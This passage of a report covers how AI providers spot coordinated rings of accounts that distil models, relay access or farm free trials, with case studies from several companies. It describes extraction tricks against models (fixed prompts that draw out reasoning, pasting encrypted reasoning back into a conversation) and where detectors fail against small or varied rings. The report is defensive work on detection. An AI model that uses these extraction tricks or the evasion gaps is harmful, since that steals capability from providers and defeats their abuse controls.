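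Rings are harder to detect in real data than in this example. Khilar tested text detectors by adding invented rings to real ChatGPT conversations, treating each IP address as an account. In the main tests, the ring made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. The detectors found rings that sent dataset-like prompts, such as generated maths problems, in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the ring made up only 0.4% to 2.5% of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that caught it reliably while keeping false alarms low. The ring of 400 in this example is at the bottom of that range.

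In a related test with larger populations, even a very small ring, taken as a whole, still stood out from ordinary groups. The detector failed because it picked the wrong accounts to test. The method did much better when Khilar revealed 30% of a ring's accounts, recovering 96% to 100% of the ring. For the invented ring, that would mean already knowing 120 of the 400 accounts. Khilar also gave the method the ring's size and an ideal threshold, which a provider wouldn't have.

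### Updating the clusters

A provider can't recalculate everything each time an account opens. Liu's payment platform processes new data every four hours and provisionally assigns new accounts to the nearest existing cluster. It refreshes these assignments daily, but runs the full clustering algorithm only once a week to look for new clusters. This cut the daily update from more than two hours to under 15 minutes. The platform also gives older links less weight, multiplying each link's weight by e^(−0.01 × days), which halves it about every 69 days.

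An AI provider would probably have to check new accounts sooner, because a trial account can do its damage before the next four-hour batch. The provider would compare each new account with known clusters at sign-up and again after its first few requests. At sign-up, the provider would have the account's identifiers and telemetry, but no prompts or daily pattern of use. The weekly run would still help find rings that nobody has noticed and link an operator's replacement accounts to earlier ones.

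Stripe recommends collecting these signals for two to four weeks before acting on them, so that a company can see which ones are predictive and how many sign-ups each control would affect.

### Detection without text

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, which means the provider doesn't keep the text of their requests. Anthropic describes a platform that used a service with this arrangement to hide what its customers, who included virologists, were asking Claude. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its models for such research would require "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

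The provider can still use the combined score without prompts by leaving out P and dividing the result by the sum of the remaining weights, 0.65. But this makes some honest customers harder to distinguish from a ring. Suppose account D belongs to a company that monitors the news around the clock with the most capable model. Its similarity to A is 0.97 for timing, 0.90 for model and 0.05 for prompts.

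| Pair | Score with text | Score without text |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both in the ring) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A and C (ordinary user) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| A and D (automated news monitoring) | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Without text, D passes the 0.7 threshold and looks almost as similar to A as B does. If 1,000 honest customers were like D, the ring would make up only 29% of a cluster of 1,400.

More precise timing can recover some of what is lost. Khilar's timing study uses only when each request arrives and when its answer ends to look for signs of a dispatcher, the operator's code that decides which account sends each request. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once. When one finishes, another soon starts, so the accounts take turns instead of acting together.

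Khilar measures this with a ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each account

For unrelated users, R is about 1. Suppose instead that the number of busy accounts among the 40 is always seven or eight, equally often. The variance of that number is 0.25. Each account is busy 18.75% of the time, so its variance is 0.1875 × 0.8125, or about 0.15, and the variances of all 40 accounts add up to about 6.1. R is therefore 0.25 / 6.1, or about 0.04. Two accounts that share an hourly timetable but not a dispatcher would not produce this pattern, so R could separate the news company from the ring.

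Timing also works better when the provider already knows part of the ring. Starting from 20% of the ring's accounts, Khilar's method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of dispatcher. The tests covered 742 accounts on a live system and up to 3,069 real accounts in logs from a production service. Without known members, a search of those logs failed to find the rings Khilar had added. The range of AUC values matters more on a large service. Among 99,600 honest accounts, about 8,000 would rank above a typical ring member at an AUC of 0.92, and none would at 1.00.

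A ring that relays strangers' requests poses the opposite problem, because its prompts are available but have little in common. If the prompt similarity between A and B fell to 0.1, their score would drop from 0.80 to 0.52, barely above D's 0.49. A provider could run the clustering twice, once with the normal weight on prompts and once with a low or zero weight.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it uses metadata to identify relay accounts and text classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the classifiers have a false positive rate below 0.1% and block requests such as one to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. A classifier can check a request as it arrives, so it doesn't necessarily need stored text. It will miss accounts in a ring that send only ordinary questions, but the accounts it catches could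 be the known members that timing analysis needs. Khilar proposes this combination, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it uses one like it.

### Traffic through other companies

Anthropic reports that relay services spread their traffic across its API and third-party cloud platforms. The provider may then see only part of a ring, and it also lacks the sign-up and payment records that a cloud platform holds. If half of the 400 accounts came through a cloud platform that shared no account-level data, the provider could compare only 200 accounts, and the number of pairs of accounts within the ring would fall from 79,800 to 19,900. The smaller ring would also be harder to distinguish from accounts that are similar by chance.

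Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies, but it hasn't described a system for clustering accounts across companies. The companies could exchange scrambled versions of card numbers or device details, which match if the originals match. This wouldn't work for behaviour, because patterns of activity that are similar but not identical would produce different scrambled values.

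### Privacy rules

Linking accounts can reveal that the same person owns accounts they have deliberately kept apart, such as a personal account and a work account. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but companies must show that they need the data and that users' rights don't outweigh their purpose. They must also limit how much data they collect and how long they keep it. A provider could store an embedding and delete the text, but the embedding would still reveal something about what the user asked, and a zero data retention contract might forbid keeping it.

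The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Losing a free trial probably wouldn't qualify, but losing an account that someone needs for work might. Liu's platform sends its clusters to human reviewers and doesn't close accounts automatically.

Using only metadata isn't necessarily more private. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata. Metadata can also stand in for nationality. A detector that gives weight to an Asian time zone will raise the scores of honest users there. Okta reports that Anthropic plans to remove its time-zone system now that it has developed other methods. Liu recommends checking the demographics of clusters so that a detector doesn't disproportionately affect particular groups.

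## How can a provider tell an abusive cluster from a legitimate one?

In the invented example, 40 people who had followed the same tutorial ended up in a cluster with 380 members of the ring, and the similarity scores could not separate the two groups. Banning the whole cluster would ban those 40 people too. To avoid this, a provider needs to know which honest groups resemble rings, and it needs evidence from outside the clustering.

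### Legitimate groups that behave alike

Honest accounts can cluster for many reasons. Deng and Ruan note that payment users may group by age or gender instead of by fraud. Xi, in *Quantifying Cluster Quality with Unsupervised Machine Learning*, gives the example of a bank employee who takes applications by phone and may enter 80 to 100 of them in a week. Because they all come from one computer, they can look like the work of one fraudster. Software faults can also create clusters, as when an app fails to record device IDs and fills the field with zeros, so that unrelated users appear to share a device.

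Xi, who works for the fraud-detection company DataVisor, describes ordinary users as erratic, but many honest customers of AI services run scripts and agents.

A class of 200 students with the same assignment may open accounts in one week, paste in the same question and leave after the deadline, which can make them look like an abusive ring. The provider could compare the accounts again, leaving out the text of the assignment. Most of the students would then look unrelated, while accounts in an abusive ring would still share a timetable and a choice of model.

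A company's staff share an office network and working hours, which causes no confusion if the company has a single organisation account. But a small firm may use one card to buy separate subscriptions for its staff, which looks like one person collecting allowances. According to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), a summary of news reports by the German consultancy ctsd, OpenAI now limits the number of paid ChatGPT subscriptions per device and per card. The limits are meant to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions instead of buying a more expensive plan. OpenAI hasn't published them, so the firm can't tell in advance whether it will exceed them.

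Everyone who uses the same agent program sends the same standard instructions, so a provider can't identify abuse from those instructions and has to look at how the program gets access. DoNews' *OpenAI回应Codex限额异常* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, describes OpenAI's investigation of irregular usage limits on its coding agent, Codex. Most of the affected users had turned subscriptions into shared API access with a program called sub2api, which triggered OpenAI's fraud controls. People who used OpenAI's official sign-in had no trouble, even with permitted outside programs such as OpenCode. Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) describes a stricter rule at Google, whose terms allow it to suspend access to its coding app, Antigravity, if someone uses the app's login in an outside tool. The same cluster could therefore be legitimate at one provider and abusive at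 another.

Researchers who run a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, may send thousands of prompts from one template through several accounts. Someone collecting data for illicit distillation does much the same. If the prompts match a published benchmark and stop when it ends, the accounts are more likely to belong to researchers, although a distiller can use published questions too.

A provider can't tell an authorised reseller from a relay service by behaviour, because both pass on requests from many unrelated customers. Only the reseller's contract with the provider distinguishes them, so the provider has to check flagged clusters against a list of its authorised resellers.

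### How the base rate limits precision

If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

The table assumes 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The first row uses the share of fraudsters in the Bestpay data.

| Base rate | Abusive accounts flagged per 100,000 | Legitimate accounts flagged per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.78% | 11,024 | 862 | 93% |
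| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |

To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the detector could flag only about one legitimate account in 11,000.

This detector flags 80% of abusive accounts and 1% of legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of abuse by 80. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 80 to 999, or a probability of about 7%. A second, equally strong and independent signal would multiply the odds by 80 again and raise the probability to about 86%. But signals from the same cluster are rarely independent. Users of one agent program have similar prompts and similar timing because they share the program, so counting both as separate signals would overstate the evidence against them.

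The arithmetic also applies to whole clusters. If 10 of 1,000 clusters are rings and the detector has the same error rates, it will flag eight rings and about ten legitimate groups.

### Where an AI provider's labels come from

A failed payment is the fastest label but weak evidence, because honest people's cards expire or reach their limits. Chargebacks are stronger evidence, but free accounts don't produce them. An investigation can establish much more than either. Cloud companies, other AI companies and the owners of stolen keys can also report abuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining proactive detection with user reports, but users are unlikely to notice account farming because the farmed accounts don't interact with them.

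Detectors need labels for legitimate accounts too. Upheld appeals and investigations that clear an account can supply some. Xi recommends using a few such labels to remove harmless clusters.

Bans give a provider many labels, but a ban does not prove coordinated abuse, or even misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its reasons for banning accounts, given in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, include opening an account from an unsupported location. Someone who did this may have used Claude only for homework.

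A detector trained on past bans could learn to flag traits unrelated to abuse. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) says one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, and that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause. If it was, a detector trained on these bans as examples of abuse could learn to associate Russian speakers with abuse rings. A provider should therefore record the reason for each ban and train only on bans for the kind of abuse it wants to detect.

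Some bans are also mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. In the first half of 2026, it overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. Appeals equalled about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%.

We can't tell from these figures how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans. If every banned user had appealed and won as often as those who did appeal, there would have been 1.2 million successful appeals. The real number of wrong bans is probably well below that, because an operator with spare accounts has little reason to appeal. But it could be far above 42,000, because many honest users may give up.

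### Testing for an excess of confirmed cases

Suppose the provider has confirmed 50 of its 100,000 accounts as abusive. If these were spread at random, a cluster of 400 accounts would contain 400 × 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 of them on average. Now suppose the 400-account cluster that holds the ring contains 12 of them, 60 times the expected number, and the other 38 belong to unrelated abusers. Only 3% of the cluster's accounts are confirmed as abusive, so a rule like FraudJudger's, which requires 70%, would not flag the cluster.

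A better rule asks how likely such an excess would be by chance. Let N be the number of accounts, K the number confirmed as abusive and n the size of the cluster. If the confirmed accounts were scattered at random, the probability of finding exactly i of them in the cluster would be

P(i) = C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up P(i) for every number from the observed count upwards gives the p-value, the probability of an excess at least this large. Statisticians know this calculation as the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test.

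| Confirmed accounts in a cluster of 400 | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.005% |
| 12 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

Two confirmed accounts in a cluster are weak evidence of abuse when the provider is testing many clusters. If it divides all 100,000 accounts into 250 clusters of 400, about four clusters will contain two or more confirmed accounts by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the provider can flag only clusters with a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 250, or 0.02%. A cluster of 400 then needs at least four confirmed accounts, and the ring's cluster has 12.

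The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clusters instead of trying to avoid them all. The provider sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.02%, the second with 0.04%, the third with 0.06% and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that cluster and every cluster before it. A tenth p-value of 0.1% passes because its limit is 0.2%. Three confirmed accounts could then be enough to flag a cluster. With either method, a provider that repeats the test every week or tries several ways of clustering has to count those tests as well.

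A tiny p-value shows that the confirmed abusive accounts are concentrated in the cluster, but it doesn't show that the other 388 accounts are abusive. A ring of 12 abusive accounts among 388 student accounts would produce the same p-value.

The test also assumes that investigators found each confirmed account separately, but they often confirm one account and then check others that share its card or device. If the clustering uses the same links, those accounts will end up in the same cluster even if the other accounts in it are unrelated to them.

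One remedy is to count only the account that started each investigation. Suppose the 50 confirmed accounts came from 20 investigations. If all 12 in the cluster came from one investigation, the cluster contains only one starting account, and the p-value is about 8%, too high to count as evidence against the cluster. If the 12 came from three investigations, the p-value is about 0.007%, and the cluster still passes the Bonferroni test.

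The number of accounts investigators cleared matters as much as the number they confirmed as abusive. Twelve confirmed cases out of 15 accounts checked would suggest that most of the cluster is abusive, while 12 out of 400 would mean that the rest are innocent. A provider that stores only confirmed abuse cases can't tell these situations apart.

### Learning when most accounts have no verdict

An ordinary classifier trained with 12 accounts labelled abusive and the other 388 labelled legitimate would learn that the ring's behaviour is mostly legitimate. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this by treating the 388 as unknown.

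*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) does this with one extra number, η, the share of fraudulent cases that auditors haven't confirmed. If a model thinks an account is abusive with probability p, then

- the probability that it has a confirmed label is (1 − η)p
- the probability that it has none is 1 − (1 − η)p.

Suppose investigators have confirmed only 3% of abusive accounts, so η, the share left unlabelled, is 0.97. Suppose also that the model gives an unlabelled account a 90% probability of being abusive. An ordinary classifier sets η to zero, which implies that such an account would have no label only 10% of the time, so training would push the model's estimate down. With η at 0.97, the account would have no label 97.3% of the time, so the missing label hardly lowers the estimate.

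The same reasoning gives an estimate for the cluster. If investigators confirm 3% of abusive accounts everywhere, 12 confirmed accounts suggest 12 ÷ 0.03 = 400 abusive ones, but if they confirm half, the estimate is only 24. The labels may fit both explanations, so the result depends heavily on η. The model estimates η along with the probabilities, but the observed labels provide limited information about it.

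This calculation assumes that every abusive account is equally likely to be labelled. That is rarely true, because investigators usually look at the busiest accounts or those that an existing rule has flagged. *PUe* (2026) proposes weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. Suppose investigators confirm 20% of very busy abusive accounts and 1% of quiet ones. Ten confirmed busy accounts then stand for 50, while ten confirmed quiet accounts stand for 1,000. Without the weights, the model would learn that abusers are usually busy.

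*PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) addresses the same problem with clustering and a logistic model. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) concentrates on labelled cases that are hard to separate from legitimate ones. In a ring, those might be the accounts that best imitate ordinary users. But weighting can't help with a scheme that investigators never find, because it has no labelled cases.

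### Choosing which accounts to investigate

A provider can often learn more by investigating an account in a large unlabelled cluster than by investigating the most suspicious accounts. The result could settle what to do about hundreds of other accounts, whereas the provider learns little from confirming another member of a known ring.

The provider should check randomly chosen members of a cluster, because checking the most suspicious ones would tell it much less about the rest. If 95% of the cluster is abusive, five random checks have a 77% chance of all finding abuse. The chance falls to 3% if half the cluster is abusive, and to one in 100,000 if a tenth is. Five checks can therefore usually distinguish a ring from a class with a few cheats. If 20 random checks all find abuse, the provider can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the cluster is abusive.

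A mixed result is useful too. If 18 of the 20 accounts belong to the ring and the other two followed a tutorial, investigators can look for something that separates the two groups, such as account age or conversations about other subjects, and use it to split the cluster.

The provider could also use some of its checks on clusters where the classifier is unsure, and some on accounts chosen at random from the whole service. Random checks find little abuse, but they are the only ones that don't depend on what the provider already suspects. If the provider records each account's chance of being chosen, it will have the exact weights that *PUe* would otherwise need to estimate.

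### Testing the detector fairly

The usual way to test a classifier is to split the labelled accounts at random into a training set and a test set. For rings, this makes the test too easy. If 280 of the ring's 400 accounts are in the training set, the detector only has to recognise 120 near-copies of accounts it has seen, so the result is a poor guide to how it would do against a new operator. Deng and Ruan describe no precaution against this in their test on Bestpay's data.

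In a fair test, each ring's accounts all go in the same set, either training or test. The detector trains on earlier accounts and is tested on later ones, and its training uses only the labels the provider had when the training period ended. If that period ended on 1 March and investigators confirmed a February account as abusive in May, that label is left out of the training data, because a detector running in March could not have used it. The provider also needs to wait several months after the test period before scoring the detector, so that late labels can arrive.

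Results should count rings as well as accounts. If a test has one ring of 4,000 accounts and nine rings of 20, a detector that finds only the large one has a recall of 96% by accounts but 10% by rings. The number of rings also limits how precisely the test can measure the share of rings a detector finds. If it finds eight out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, however many accounts those rings contain.

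The test set should include known student classes, companies, benchmark runs and resellers, and the provider should report how many of these groups the detector flags. The set should also have a realistic base rate, or the provider should recalculate precision for a realistic rate with the formula above. Recall is the hardest figure to measure because it depends on abuse that nobody has found. With 80% recall at a base rate of 1%, only 0.2% of the unflagged accounts are abusive, so a random check of 500 of them would find about one abusive account.

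### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can slow accounts down, ask for identification or suspend them, and a mistake costs the user much more in some cases than in others. If p is the probability that an account is abusive, S the saving from acting against an abusive account and C the cost of acting against a legitimate one, the expected benefit is

pS − (1 − p)C

In this table, each abusive free trial costs the provider $25, as it did at the AI company that Stripe's head of data described. The other figures are invented, with a rate limit preventing half of the loss, an identity check preventing 80%, and a wrongful suspension costing far more than either.

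| Response | Saving per abusive account | Cost per legitimate account | Best response when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | $12.50 | $0.50 | about 4% to 38% |
| Identity check | $20 | $5 | about 38% to 99% |
| Suspension | $25 | $500 | above 99% |

With these costs, a flag from the detector in the base-rate table would never be enough on its own to justify suspension. The best response is a rate limit at 7% precision and an identity check at 45% or 93%. If each abusive account caused $10,000 of damage, however, suspension would be the best response once the probability of abuse reached about 20%.

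A rate limit has to apply to the whole cluster, because a ring of abusive accounts can get around limits on single accounts. Honest accounts in the cluster then share the reduced allowance with the ring.

Identity checks suit the cluster of 420 accounts, 90% of which belong to the ring, because most of the tutorial's followers could pass, while the operator would need hundreds of identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for ID as part of "routine platform integrity checks", and verification typically takes less than five minutes. Anthropic doesn't accept student IDs, so some members of a class may have no acceptable ID.

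Others will refuse to show ID. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) quotes a Claude subscriber who would rather cancel. The comment was about age checks and comes from an online forum, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would leave. But it shows that an abandoned check isn't proof of abuse, so the provider should treat an account with an abandoned check as unlabelled.

Wrongful suspensions are well documented. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", and said it had restored them. In November 2026, Google disabled the account of a developer called Noah. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* that Google's notice to Noah cited use of the account alongside multiple others to break Google's rules, and included a suggestion that a bot might have created it. According to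 Noah, starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had triggered Google's fraud detection. A farmed account that an operator has kept in reserve could show the same pattern.

Google said the suspension was a mistake and had nothing to do with AI use. It restored the account within a day, but Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and direct contact with someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only an appeal form.

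The harm from a mistake also depends on how much the provider disables. A person whose Google account is suspended can lose access to email, photos and password resets. Another developer, in a post Sharma quotes, said that when his payments account was frozen, he lost his advertising income and his YouTube channel was suspended from its revenue programme. Google says that it normally responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity by warning the user and then disabling only that service. It is also using more text-message verification so that people can recover accounts themselves. This is quick for honest users, but a ring can rent phone numbers to pass the check.

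Companies face a similar problem on a larger scale. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites reports that a whole company can lose access to Claude at once, and warns that the company's billing and administrative controls may not change at the same time. A provider that suspends an organisation should make sure someone there can still appeal and manage payments.

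Anthropic lets people with banned personal accounts log in to appeal. An upheld appeal is evidence about the rest of the cluster. If one student shows that a flagged account was part of a class, the provider can review the other 199 accounts without waiting for each student to appeal.

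## What have AI companies found by linking accounts?

Anthropic, OpenAI and companies that sell fraud detection have described cases in which they linked accounts and acted against them as a group. Most of these descriptions give more detail about the size of a ring than about how anyone found it.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings, groups them with k-means and has a model describe each cluster. In normal use, it then removes small clusters, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

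*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, explains that safety investigations skip these last two protections so that Anthropic can identify the accounts involved. Only a few authorised staff can see the results.

The paper reports three cases of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of this kind, and it says it removed these accounts because they were coordinated, not because of the content. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts turned out to come from people reselling access.

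The keyword case shows that clustering can reveal abuse that a check on single conversations would miss. But the paper doesn't give the number of accounts involved, the evidence that convinced investigators they were coordinated, or the number of similar clusters that proved innocent. Anthropic says it takes no automated action based on Clio's clusters alone.

Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it is poorly suited to finding a relay service's accounts. Anthropic hasn't said whether its newer tools for detecting coordinated accounts build on Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) covers a separate problem, how someone could extract private information from the summaries Clio produces in normal use.

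### The February 2026 distillation cases

The 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) and 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's February 2026 accusations against three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The table separates the evidence linking the accounts to each other from the evidence linking them to a company.

| Company accused | Exchanges | What linked the accounts | What pointed to the company |
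|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

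Anthropic also says it used IP addresses to identify the companies, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same operators on their own services.

The DeepSeek case is the closest match to the clustering method. Anthropic thinks the operator was load balancing, or spreading requests over many accounts so that none got too many. But this case accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic names no specific signals that linked the accounts in the two larger campaigns, although it says the prompts in all three were unusually repetitive and narrowly focused.

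Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types, which reached Claude by different routes. These types may differ in their limits, payment records and normal use, so a detector that compares these features could put one operator's accounts in several clusters. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, compared with about 670 across all three campaigns.

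Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch like this could help link accounts, but it would be weak evidence at a launch, when many honest customers also try the new model.

Anthropic also describes a relay service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say which company used the relay or whether these accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, one relay service ran most of the accounts in the February total.

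### The accusations against Alibaba

In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts had made more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

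Anthropic gave much higher figures in its September report on misuse. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators wanted to train Alibaba's Qwen models on Claude's reasoning, which is the working a model writes before its final answer. Every request they sent included a fixed prompt that made Claude write this reasoning between text tags.

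The two totals can't be added together, because both cover the period from 1 May to 5 June. If the traffic in the June letter was steady at 640,000 exchanges a day, about 23 million exchanges fell in the shared period, leaving 128 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July. That is 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate and not far below the reported peak. It isn't clear from the September report whether the campaign grew that much or Anthropic discovered after writing the letter that more of the traffic in May belonged to Alibaba.

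The numbers of accounts are also hard to compare. The June figure counts all the accounts used over 45 days, while the figure of 3,500 is the number at the peak. The September report says Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the second pool, which took over when the company banned the first.

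The accounts in the June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. Spread over the full 45 days, that would be only 26 a day, which many honest users exceed, but over five days it would be about 230 a day. How suspicious each account looked on its own therefore depends on how long it lasted, which the Reuters report doesn't mention.

### Other campaigns in the September report

In the report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies in all. For three besides Alibaba, it gives enough detail to estimate how heavily the operators used each account. The last column is calculated as if every account were active throughout the period.

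| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A rule that flagged accounts with more than 100 exchanges a day could have caught many of the accounts that Alibaba and Zhipu used, but probably few of those that Xiaomi and Moonshot used. These estimates rely on rough averages. Zhipu's figure covers only exchanges that went through one part of its system, and the accounts that Moonshot used may have carried other traffic.

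The content of the requests also differed. Every request in the Alibaba campaign contained the same fixed prompt, which Anthropic could look for. Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests from customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi. These many customers had different purposes, so a search for similar prompts would have been much less useful. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic doesn't say what revealed this network.

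Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, and attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts were involved. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but didn't use Claude to answer customers.

The other two companies are accused of getting Claude's outputs in ways that account clustering alone might never trace to them. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Grouping accounts could lead Anthropic to such an intermediary, but not to the company that later bought the transcripts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company and sold access to real customers. The relay offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and none of MiniMax's own.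 Anthropic takes this as a sign that the relay's purpose was to collect training data, but the evidence is circumstantial, because a relay might offer only those models because customers want them.

Links between accounts also helped in a case unrelated to distillation. Anthropic found an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account's operator had logged in through the same proxies as an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to belong to a relay service with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had written the grant application.

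### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar trick on Claude.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts fitting the extraction pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

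Four prompts per user is far too few to trigger a usage limit. The requests were recognisable because ordinary users have little reason to paste encrypted reasoning into a new conversation. Once OpenAI knew about the trick, it could have found many of the accounts by searching for such requests, without any clustering. But that search would also have caught anyone who had discovered the trick independently, and outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August. OpenAI says it is unclear whether all the activity was related.

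It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI detected the campaign. Johnson reports that OpenAI first spotted activity on 1 July, while OpenAI's post says the earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July. OpenAI may have noticed this activity as it happened or found it later in its records. The rise from 4,000 to 15,000 suspicious users within days could mean that the campaign grew, that OpenAI searched more widely, or both. OpenAI told Johnson that it wouldn't share more information, for security reasons.

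Anthropic mentions a tracker of distillation threats that Google published in 2026. Johnson reports that security experts at Google and elsewhere say Chinese companies buy thousands of Claude and ChatGPT accounts on black or grey markets. This supports the general picture, but it isn't a specific case with a known number of linked accounts.

### Free trials and free credits

The results for free-trial abuse come from vendors describing their own products. Lin and Wang, who work on Radar at Stripe, report that the product blocked more than 550,000 high-risk free trials at four AI businesses in two months. They estimate this saved $4.4 million in computing costs.

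Radar scores each trial using data from across Stripe's network. It checks whether the card has been used for a trial that led to a paid subscription, whether the card is virtual and whether the email domain is new or temporary. It also uses the device and the timing of the session. Stripe can therefore notice when a card has been used for trials at several companies, even if each company saw it only once. Lin and Wang don't say whether the system forms clusters, so these results support using shared identifiers and payment history more than grouping accounts by behaviour.

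The 550,000 figure is the number of trials the model rated as risky, not the number confirmed as abuse. If Radar's precision was 95%, as Stripe said in its April talk, the total includes about 27,500 legitimate trials. It may also include trials by people who weren't running several accounts, because Lin and Wang's definition of abuse covers "missed cancellations" as well as repeated sign-ups.

The estimated saving works out at $8 per blocked trial, much less than the $25 per trial that Stripe's head of data gave for one large AI company. The trials at these four businesses may have been cheaper, or Stripe may have assumed that some blocked users would have used little. Lin and Wang don't explain the calculation.

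Stripe is in a good position to test Radar properly because businesses that haven't turned on the blocking feature can still see which payments it would have blocked. Stripe could report how many of the trials Radar would have blocked led to a paid subscription, compared with trials that Radar considered safe. It could also compare Radar with a simple limit of one trial per card. Lin and Wang report neither comparison.

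The coding tool Kilo Code faced account farming soon after it began giving new users free credits in 2025. According to Stytch, which supplied its detection system, the team noticed bursts of sign-ups from unusual IP ranges, all claiming credits at once. Operators had created thousands of accounts to resell or to relay requests through. Kilo Code required users to sign in with a Google account, but operators could create or buy those in bulk. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, worked only briefly.

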